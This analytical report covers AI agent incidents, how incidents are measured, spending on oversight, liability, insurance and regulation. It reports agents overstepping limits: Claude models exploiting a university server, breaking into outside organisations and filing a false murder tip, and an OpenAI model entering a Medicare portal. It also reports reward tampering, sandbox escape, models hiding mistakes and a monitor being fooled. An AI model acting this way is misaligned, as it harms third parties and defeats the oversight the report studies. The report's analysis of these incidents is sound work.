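Anthropic also described cases in which Claude got around a restriction to finish a job. Mythos 5, working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Another Claude model couldn't reach a university tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the break-ins during its security tests. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring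 can reliably catch this behaviour.

OpenAI had a similar case in Australia on 18 June, when one of its models was researching public healthcare costs and entered restricted parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes) describes it as a research model, so the case belongs with OpenAI's own work rather than customer use. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files.

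OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what else happened. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that investigators were still examining that allegation in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

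### How far these incidents apply to customers

Anthropic believes the behaviour in its four security tests is unlikely in ordinary use, because customers don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Customers' agents also run with safeguards that the tests lacked. These are good reasons not to treat the break-in at Hugging Face as a forecast of what a shop's coding agent will do.

The October cases weaken the first point, though. An agent that will exploit a server to finish a scientific analysis doesn't need anyone to order an attack. Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The PocketOS agent did much the same when a credential didn't match, and it was running on a released model and working for a customer.

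All three settings give evidence that agents' persistence is a risk for customers. We have much less reason to expect customers' agents to invent identities or form a group that attacks another company. We need counts to know how often a customer's agent oversteps, and these cases don't provide them.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, numbers its incidents, and an event on 6 May 2026 is number 1499. The database covers AI incidents of every kind, so this number is not a count of failures by agents. Incident 1499, for example, is about a law firm's alleged use of Claude. The database files it under false or misleading information, and a chatbot could have caused the same harm.

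The entry also shows how the collection works. It combines two reports into one incident, names the editor responsible, and describes the harm as alleged. It lists the systems involved as Claude and "large language models", which doesn't show whether an agent was acting through tools. Anyone counting agent incidents would have to read the underlying reports and decide case by case.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents by automatically scanning news articles. The method is quick and broad, but the count depends on what journalists choose to cover. News outlets worldwide report on an agent that files a false murder tip, but probably not on one that corrupts a small company's accounts.

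A database's total also depends on what it counts as one incident. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and Anthropic counts them as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in usually counts as one too, though it involved many agents and several victims. If a database counted each organisation that an agent entered without permission, its total for 2026 would be several times higher.

### What company surveys measure

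Surveys can find incidents that never reach the press. Salt Security, which sells products for securing the connections between software systems, recently reported that 49.8% of security and technology professionals surveyed had confirmed or suspected that an AI agent took unauthorised action in the previous 12 months. Cross, who relays the figure, does not give the sample size or the wording of the question.

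Cross also writes that nearly half of all organisations have experienced an unintended agent action. The survey doesn't support this. It counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, several respondents may work for the same organisation, and people who answer a security company's survey may be unusually worried about security. Salt Security benefits if readers think the problem is widespread.

Even if exactly half of organisations had a confirmed incident, we wouldn't know the incident rate. A company that runs more agents has more chances for at least one to go wrong. If incidents are independent, the share of companies with at least one is:

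share affected = 1 − e^(−incident rate × tasks per company)

If each company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, then 49.8% of companies being affected means about seven incidents per million tasks. If each company runs only 1,000 tasks, it means about 700 per million. If every company doubled its use while the incident rate per task stayed the same, the share of companies affected would rise from 50% to about 75%.

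The survey could also understate the problem. Only 12.5% of organisations in Salt Security's research could consistently trace everything an agent did from the first instruction to the final result. The others may have had incidents they never noticed.

Two other surveys that Cross cites are less useful for learning what has gone wrong with agents. IBM, which sells software for governing AI, found that 80% of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had seen an AI-related incident reach their board or top management in the past year. "AI-related" could include a chatbot's wrong answer or an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot. Workato, which sells automation software, measured worry rather than past incidents when it found that almost two-thirds of IT executives expect an agent to cause a public security or compliance incident within 18 months.

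### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents reported

The number of incidents the public hears about can rise even as agents become safer. Suppose customers' agents complete a million tasks in one year and cause one incident per 100,000 tasks. If people report a fifth of those incidents, the public hears about two. The next year, the agents complete ten million tasks, the incident rate halves, and people report two-fifths of the incidents. The public then hears about 20, ten times as many.

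Exposure has certainly grown, because agents have gained many more users and take on longer tasks.

Reporting has changed too, and the dates of the developers' own incidents show how much. The table leaves out the UK tests.

| Incident | Setting | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | Security test | January | 9 September |
| Three other Claude models enter outside systems | Security tests | April or later | 30 July |
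| Gemini guesses logins | Security test | May | 19 September |
| OpenAI model enters Medicare statistics site | Developer's research | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Security test | July | 21 July |
| Claude submits false murder tip | Automated test | 18 July | 9 October |

The incidents happened between January and July, but public accounts of them only began to appear in late July, and then many appeared close together. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to look for and disclose its own cases. Bot Mutiny reports that Google didn't disclose the Gemini case until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

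Developers have since promised to publish more. In September OpenAI introduced a process for reporting its models' misbehaviour and released six reports covering the previous six months, as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains. All six cases came from training or tests and included attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Anthropic also plans more frequent reports. The number of publicly reported cases will probably rise as a result, even if the models improve.

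None of this shows that the incident rate has fallen. More capable models could be causing more harm per task while better reporting and wider use hide the change. Victims also miss incidents. When Anthropic first contacted organisations that Claude had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had detected anything. The number of reported incidents, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how much harm agents cause.

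Small numbers also make changes from year to year hard to interpret. Suppose a database records four serious agent incidents one year and eight the next. Even if exposure, reporting and the true rate had all stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time.

### The rates that can be calculated

A few publications give both the number of incidents and the amount of activity in which they occurred. These publications all cover developers' or institutes' own activity.

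| Activity | Runs with an incident | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| All models in the UK institute's tests | 10 | 122 runs | 8% |
| Anthropic's July review of security tests | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is more than ten million times the lowest, mostly because the studies count different activities as exposure. Every run at the UK institute had open internet access and a hard security task, whereas Anthropic's wider search included a vast number of transcripts from unrelated work. The rate of 1 in 69 million is calculated correctly, but it covers a mix of activities that no customer runs.

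These rates are also uncertain. Because there were only 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 under the UK institute's conditions could reasonably be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July review were repeats of one test, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

To calculate an incident rate for customer use, we would need the number of tasks or tool calls that customers' agents perform in a given period, sorted by what the agents can access. We would also need the number of incidents in that activity, dated by when they happened and counted by a fixed rule. Finally, we would need to know what share of incidents the counting method catches, which an investigator could estimate by planting known cases.

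Developers could produce much of this for their own coding agents, because they can see whole sessions. Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls shows that a developer can publish a sample of customers' agent activity without naming the customers. It estimated how many of the calls were irreversible, but not how many caused harm or exceeded the agent's authority. By comparison, Waymo publishes both the number of crashes its driverless cars have and the miles they travel, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate.

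The sample would have to be large. An estimate based on *N* incidents has a typical error of about 1 ÷ √*N*, so 25 incidents give an error of about 20%. If one customer session in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, finding 25 incidents means checking about 2.5 million sessions. A shop whose agents run 10,000 sessions a year would see about one such incident a decade, too few to estimate the rate. Only the developers and the largest operators have enough sessions to measure it.

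## What is spent on control compared with building

Limiting, monitoring and repairing AI agents and counting incidents all cost money, but nobody publishes the total. Spending on building AI is much easier to find, because most of the companies that build it report their investment to shareholders.

### What the published figures cover

The companies that run the largest cloud data centres (hyperscalers) look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). The article also quotes Goldman Sachs, which considers this figure too low and expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

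Only a few figures are available for spending on control. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team within a year, and the promise doesn't show how much it spent. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI models, and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. Neither figure covers safety staff, research or an operator's monitoring budget. A shop that pays for log storage, a monitoring service and an employee's time to read alerts would probably record these under three different headings in its accounts.

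Even an accurate total would be hard to interpret. Suppose developers and operators together spent $8 billion a year on control, or 1% of the hyperscalers' $800 billion investment. Part of the $8 billion would already be counted in the $800 billion, because monitors and safety experiments run on the same chips as everything else. The $800 billion also buys buildings that will last for decades and computers that do many jobs besides running agents.

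Security work is also hard to classify. In spring 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Both changes help contain the company's own agents, but they also protect against theft, so Anthropic would have had good reason to make them even if it ran no agents.

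Control software can cost little to copy, so a small budget may protect a lot of activity. For example, a monitor that takes $20 million to develop can serve a thousand operators with little extra development. The monitor still costs money each time it runs, and it costs the most when it reads closely.

A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect control. It would be more useful to know how much harm an extra dollar of checking prevents. Nobody has measured that either, but companies sometimes give up something valuable for safety, which shows roughly how much they think safety is worth.

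### Two decisions with a price

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year and each was away for three months, their time cost about $19 million. Delaying the features may well have cost more, but Anthropic hasn't published an estimate.

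Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its staff were using agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring could not handle, and it expected its new Mythos model to attract well-funded attackers. Because a theft of that model would have hurt Anthropic badly, its security effort shows that a developer will pay to protect itself, but is weaker evidence that a developer will pay to protect other people. The effort also missed model evaluations, especially those in outside companies' test environments, where Claude broke into other organisations' systems.

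An Anthropic experiment suggests that spending money to remove flawed training environments is worthwhile. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. However, the experiment used a higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would, so it doesn't show how much harm an extra million dollars of quality control would prevent.

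Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the direct cost was perhaps a month or two of extra sales, plus the money spent on any training that OpenAI couldn't reuse. OpenAI also benefited from the delay, since customers might leave a developer whose agents exceed their instructions.

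### Why checking may fall behind building

In both cases the developer slowed down to let its checks catch up. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that market pressure will push many firms the other way, towards using agents whose work nobody can afford to check. Their argument compares two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

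verification cost = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience

More computing power lowers the cost of automation for all tasks at once. The cost of verification falls only if experts gain experience faster than their pay rises, or if mistakes become apparent sooner. A programmer sees a failed test within seconds, but a lender may not learn for years that an agent approved bad loans. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome throughout, even if reading the agent's work takes only an hour.

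A firm gains by automating a task when an agent costs less than a person. It can afford to check the work when verification costs less than its checking budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. In the invented example below, a person would charge $100 for each task, and the firm will pay up to $30 to check the agent's work.

| Task | Agent's cost now | Agent's cost with eight times the computing power | Verification cost | Zone now | Zone later |
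|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failed software test | $2 | $0.25 | $5 | Safe industrial | Safe industrial |
| Judge a loan application | $40 | $5 | $90 | Runaway risk | Runaway risk |
| Trace a rare network fault | $400 | $50 | $20 | Human artisan | Safe industrial |
| Choose a supplier for five years | $600 | $75 | $200 | Pure tacit | Runaway risk |

Work is cheap to automate in both the safe industrial zone and the runaway risk zone, but a firm can afford to check it only in the safe industrial zone. People still do the work in the other two zones, and a firm can afford to check it in the human artisan zone but not in the pure tacit zone.

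With eight times the computing power, all four tasks are worth automating, but the firm can still afford to check only two. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to check. In the example, it grows from zero to 50%. The initial zero is misleading because an agent is already judging loans unchecked. The subtraction offsets that task against the network fault, which is easy to check but not yet worth automating. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the danger comes from tasks in the runaway risk zone, whose share here rises from 25% to 50%.

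Catalini and colleagues also expect verification cost to rise. People learn to check work partly by doing it, so agents that take over junior jobs reduce the supply of future checkers. In their model, experience eventually settles in proportion to the time people spend practising, so halving that time eventually halves experience and doubles verification cost. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but it will take years to see whether there are fewer good checkers.

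The Nobel-winning economist Roger Myerson raises a related worry in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If AI reduces what employers will pay for human intelligence, people have less reason to invest in their own education. He suggests that a tax on AI could pay for education subsidies. Such a tax would affect both costs in the model by making agents more expensive and, in time, experienced checkers more plentiful.

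In one small case, Anthropic produced training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and then froze changes to the environments.

Catalini and colleagues recommend a similar rule for agents, under which the amount of work a firm gives them depends on how much of it the firm can check. They measure the danger like this:

misdirected work = total agent work × unchecked share × share that departs from what people wanted

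If a firm's agents do a million tasks, and 2% of the 40% that go unchecked depart from what people wanted, that leaves 8,000 misdirected tasks. If the number of tasks doubles, the firm has to reduce the unchecked share to 20% to stay at 8,000, which means checking 1.6 million tasks instead of 600,000.

### When a firm gains by not checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm would take the risk because other people bear part of the loss. The expense of checks doesn't explain the decision by itself.

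Suppose using an agent saves a firm $20 per task over paying a person. One task in 1,000 goes wrong and does $30,000 of damage, an average of $30 per task. Checking a task costs $15 and prevents 90% of the damage. The firm pays for 30% of any damage that occurs, and its customers and other outsiders bear the rest.

| Choice | Firm's gain per task | Outsiders' loss per task | Overall gain per task |
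|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent without checks | $11.00 | $21.00 | −$10.00 |
| Agent with checks | $4.10 | $2.10 | $2.00 |

The firm earns most by skipping the checks, even though that is the worst choice overall. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Catalini and colleagues call this one the "Trojan Horse" externality because the agent's work looks fine until the damage appears. A check costs $15 and prevents $27 of damage on average, so the firm will pay for it only if it bears more than about 56% of the damage.

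The result depends just as much on the other numbers. If a check cost $5, the firm would earn $14.10 with checks and would choose them without a new law. If only one task in 10,000 went wrong, the average damage would be $3, and skipping a $15 check would be best for everyone. The harmful outcome occurs only if failures are serious or frequent, checks use up much of what the agent saves, and outsiders bear most of the loss.

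Catalini and colleagues don't measure any of these quantities. Their model takes wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, so it explains how firms could come to rely on unchecked agents but can't forecast how many will.

### Reasons firms may check anyway

Many agent failures harm the operator. When an agent deletes its operator's files, the operator has to recover or replace them, so an operator who has read about PocketOS has a selfish reason to pay for backups and narrower credentials. But the PocketOS deletion also hurt the rental firms and their customers, while neither the model's developer nor the coding agent's maker lost any data. If an agent leaks customers' details or breaks into another company, much more of the harm falls on outsiders. We should therefore expect operators to guard against deletions more carefully than against leaks.

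Cheaper tools may also close the gap. In Anthropic's controlled test, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid human testers did, and it was almost certainly cheaper. Catalini and colleagues object that AI checkers give false confidence, because an agent and its checker tend to have the same blind spots. The case in which a monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation supports their point. But their model represents this problem as a penalty, which they assume is large without measuring it.

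The model's definition of verification also makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a software test, the model counts that check as ordinary automated work. Only checks that machines can't perform count as verification, so the claim that verification depends on scarce human time is close to true by definition. The model doesn't estimate how much checking remains for people after the automatic checks, which is the practical question.

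Some work is much easier to check than to do. A computer can confirm a long mathematical proof, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein structure, even if nobody understands how the AI found either one. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and contrast it with thalidomide, a drug whose long-term side effects could not yet be checked when chemists first made it. They think tamper-proof records of which model acted, with what data and with whose permission, could make more of agents' work easy to check. Such records would help establish whether an agent had permission to approve a loan, but not whether the loan was a good one.

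High verification costs might also limit agents to tasks that are easy to check. Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to spread widely were in areas where people can judge the output in seconds. Almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample concerned software engineering, where tests quickly reveal many mistakes. The reason may also be technical. In a 2025 paper that Catalini and colleagues summarise, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI has trouble learning tasks with no objective measure of success.

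If Acemoglu is right, tasks that are expensive to check are also expensive to automate for the same reason, so the runaway risk zone is smaller than it would be if the two costs varied independently. A developer can still build an agent for such a task by training it on a substitute measure, such as customer ratings or loan repayments in the first year, but the agent may then do well on that measure and badly at the actual task. Lenders that refuse to use unchecked agents may also lose business to competitors that use them and charge less. High verification costs will probably slow the spread of agents into work like lending, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

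### Jones's estimate for catastrophic risk

No firm could compensate everyone for a catastrophe that killed a noticeable share of the population, so private budgets are a poor guide to how much society should spend on preventing one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated a suitable amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

The simplest version of the estimate starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. American estimates are around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a typical person, more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that justifies spending roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce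 a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. It is proportional to the risk, so a 0.1% chance of death would justify spending about 0.5% of GDP a year. It also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. The same spending would be worth half as much if it removed only half the risk, and more spending would be wasted if nobody knew how to reduce the risk at all. Jones's fuller model allows for this uncertainty, and many of its scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even without counting future generations.

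Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 1.8% of American GDP in 2026. One percent of GDP is more than half of that, and 5% is almost three times as much. Nothing published suggests that spending on safety is close to either level. But Jones's estimate concerns disasters that kill people, and covers any spending that would reduce their risk, so an online shop can't use it to decide how much to spend on checking refunds. For ordinary incidents, an operator can compare the cost of a check with the damage it prevents, provided the operator has to pay for that damage.

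### Liability

Liability changes a firm's choice by making it pay for more of the harm. If the firm in the earlier example had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $10 per task without checks and gain $2 with them, so it would check. Catalini and colleagues model liability as an increase in the checking budget. They expect firms to hire expert checkers where failures are expensive for the firm or regulators demand high standards, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but to neglect checking where harm is spread thinly over many people.

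Even a strict law can't make a company pay more than it has. If a failure does $10 billion of damage and the company is worth $500 million, it can pay only 5% of the loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether leading AI developers fit this description, along with other reasons they might spend too little on safety. One is the race for market share, since a developer that delays a release may lose customers for good. Another is that a developer pays for safety research up front, while its rivals can use the results for free.

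A victim also has to show who was at fault. A court would need logs to decide whether the model, the harness, the tool or the operator's settings caused a deletion, and the operator may be the only party that has them. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a developer can't specify everything it wants from an agent during training, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers every situation. Courts will therefore see cases in which an agent did something that nobody had authorised or forbidden, such as Claude's false murder tip. Hadfield and Koh say economists have yet to work out which legal institutions would encourage agents to behave well.

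The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this question for European consumers. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim under the directive for destroyed or corrupted data without proving that the maker was careless, but can't claim under it for data used at work. A European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

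In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, believes the courts or the commission can deal with dangerous AI products under existing law. Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes only after the harm, and that if it worked well enough, there would be little need for the many organisations that set standards in advance for buildings and electrical products. This reply is strong where money can't repair the damage, as with a leaked medical record, but weaker where a court can put a price on the loss, as with a lost day of bookings.

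### Insurance

Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a regular premium that depends on how careful the operator is. Suppose the firm from the earlier example is liable for all damage and its agents do 10,000 tasks a year. Without checks, it can expect ten failures and $300,000 of damage. Checking everything costs $150,000 and reduces the expected damage to $30,000. An insurer that can confirm the checks can reduce the firm's premium by up to $270,000, so checking can save the firm up to $120,000 a year.

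If the insurer can't tell which customers run the checks, it has to charge them all the same price. The firm then saves $150,000 by skipping the checks, and the insurer pays for the damage. This is moral hazard, the standard objection to relying on insurers for safety. According to LawAI, a research organisation, insurers can counter it by making safety standards a condition of cover, charging careful customers less, auditing or monitoring customers, and refusing to pay those who were grossly negligent.

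The history of cyber insurance supports both sides. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes how insurers in the 2010s, worried that they couldn't assess the risk of cyberattacks, helped make multi-factor authentication a standard precaution. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and argues that it never developed ways to verify customers' security well enough to make them safer.

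Both accounts can be right. An insurer can easily ask whether a customer has turned on multi-factor authentication, but it is much harder to find out whether the customer's staff read their alerts properly. For agents, insurers could start with simple conditions, such as backups that the agent can't delete and credentials that expire, neither of which PocketOS had.

Insurers also need to know how often agents fail, and nobody has published that rate for customer use. Many insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, to build a database of AI incidents modelled on the aviation safety reporting system. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four proposals. But insurers would also need exposure figures to set premiums.

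### Standards and auditors

Myerson also considers how to encourage higher safety standards without formal government regulation. Private standards could help, but a developer that adopts strict ones alone bears the cost while its rivals keep building. Anthropic says it has slowed down on its own, but that slowing the whole industry requires coordination between companies and governments. It wants a lawful and verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. An industry-wide slowdown would also suit Anthropic commercially, since its rivals would bear the same costs.

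Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot scheme for checking that companies follow a standard. The state may approve up to five independent verification organisations, and a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifier, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. The essay recommends compulsory insurance instead. An insurer also wants to please its customers, but it loses money if it underestimates their risks.

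The same objection applies to the auditors the White House has asked for. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, and in early December they agreed dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By then the companies are also to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

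Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very limited audit. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, had already criticised the accord in October for letting the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Outsiders can at least check in the new year whether the companies met the dates. The dates apply to six large companies, five of which develop leading models, and not to the many operators who give agents passwords and payment tools.

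### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on operators, but mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's credit and screening job applicants. The Act's high-risk list does not include ordinary coding agents. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider, roughly the system's developer, must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

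The Act set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit assessment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

The Act does not specify how to oversee an agent. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum that promotes an open-source monitoring tool, argues that operators need a recorded decision to allow, block or review each important action. In its example, an agent has separate permissions to read, export and delete data. Each action may be harmless alone, but together they can amount to stealing the data and hiding the theft. The post also argues that a log nobody reads does not count as effective oversight.

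Remy Wehrung replied on the forum that the operator should first have to explain why it gave one agent all three permissions. Wehrung also compared constant supervision of agents to reviewing every keystroke a bank's employees make. Henri Sirkkavaara answered that banks already score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to people for review. These interpretations come from interested members of the public and are not binding, and the cost of complying depends heavily on which one regulators adopt. Scoring every action mainly takes computing power, but a large lender would have to hire a big team to review even a small share of its agents' activity.

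## How total harm changes as more agents run

Nobody has measured the incident rate for customers' agents, but we can still work out how harm would change with use under different assumptions. The calculation starts from this formula:

expected harm = exposure × incident rate × average loss per incident

Suppose the online shop's agents complete 10,000 tasks a year and cause one incident per 5,000 tasks, with each incident costing $3,000 on average. The shop can expect to lose $6,000 a year. If it doubles the number of tasks and nothing else changes, it can expect to lose $12,000.

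People who disagree about whether agents are becoming more dangerous may be talking about different quantities. The shop's total harm doubled, but its harm per task stayed at 60 cents. The chance of a very large loss can rise even while both of those fall. If the shop switches to a more careful agent but also gives it access to the only copy of the customer database, it will lose less money in most years, but an error that destroys the database could close the business.

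### Learning with use

People can learn from incidents. Operators narrow permissions after a loss, and a developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once. A common way to represent this is to assume that the incident rate falls as use rises, in proportion to use to the power −*b*. If the average loss stays the same, then:

total harm ∝ use × use^(−*b*) = use^(1 − *b*)

The table shows what happens when use grows tenfold.

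| Learning (*b*) | Incident rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Unchanged | 10 times as much |
| 0.3 | Halves | 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | Falls by 68% | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | Falls by 90% | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | Falls by 94% | Falls by 37% |

Total harm falls only if *b* is greater than one, which means that the incident rate more than halves each time use doubles. If *b* is between zero and one, agents become safer per task, but total harm keeps growing.

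*b* may not be positive. New operators may be less careful than the first ones, and attackers have more reason to target agents that many companies use. The average loss can also change. For example, it may grow with use because operators trust agents with larger payments. If it grows as use to the power 0.3, it cancels out the effect of learning when *b* is 0.3, and total harm is again proportional to use.

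### Waymo's crash rate

Estimating *b* requires data on exposure, such as miles driven, which exist for driverless taxis. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. It estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower.

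These rates imply about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for the human drivers. Waymo's total grows as it drives more, but if its trips replace human driving, fewer people are hurt on the roads. The same could be true of software agents, since employees also delete databases and pay the wrong refunds. To find out, someone would have to measure how often people make these mistakes in the same jobs.

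Waymo's figures show little sign of learning over the past year. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported it again at 220 million. If total crashes had followed the formula with a *b* of 0.3, the reduction would have reached about 84% by 271 million miles. This is only mild evidence against learning, because the two-point difference could be chance, Waymo was expanding into new areas, and its cars may have done most of their learning earlier.

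Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data. The human figures come from police records. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the injury rate because about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

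An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes are similar in Phoenix (71%) and Los Angeles (65%) but much higher in San Francisco (90%). The studies appear to count different sets of crashes, so both could be right, but the size of the benefit depends on the setting and the comparison used.

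Even 271 million miles are too few to answer some questions. Waymo says it cannot yet compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. It also leaves freeways out of its crash comparisons because its cars have driven few miles on them.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The November order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country. It had offered them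 in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The 82% reduction on city streets did not reveal this problem. An operator should be similarly cautious about an agent that has fixed thousands of software bugs and is about to start paying refunds. The pause also shows how a problem in a few cars can affect a whole fleet. The cars use the same driving system, so a weakness that appears in San Francisco may also exist in Miami.

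Waymo's record shows that a company can greatly expand an autonomous system without its incident rate rising. The 82% figure doesn't measure the risk from software agents, however. A mile of driving is a fairly uniform unit of exposure, but an agent's task may be a spelling correction or a bank transfer. Crashes are also hard to miss, and the law requires Waymo to report them. Quartz notes that analysts see a limit even for cars, because Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Many agents work on systems their developer has never seen and may face attackers trying to mislead them.

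### Rare failures that small tests miss

An operator whose small trials miss rare failures can also underestimate its average loss. Suppose one task in a million causes a $10 million loss. The shop is unlikely to see such a loss in its first 10,000 tasks, but the risk adds an average of $10 per task, far more than the 60 cents from ordinary incidents.

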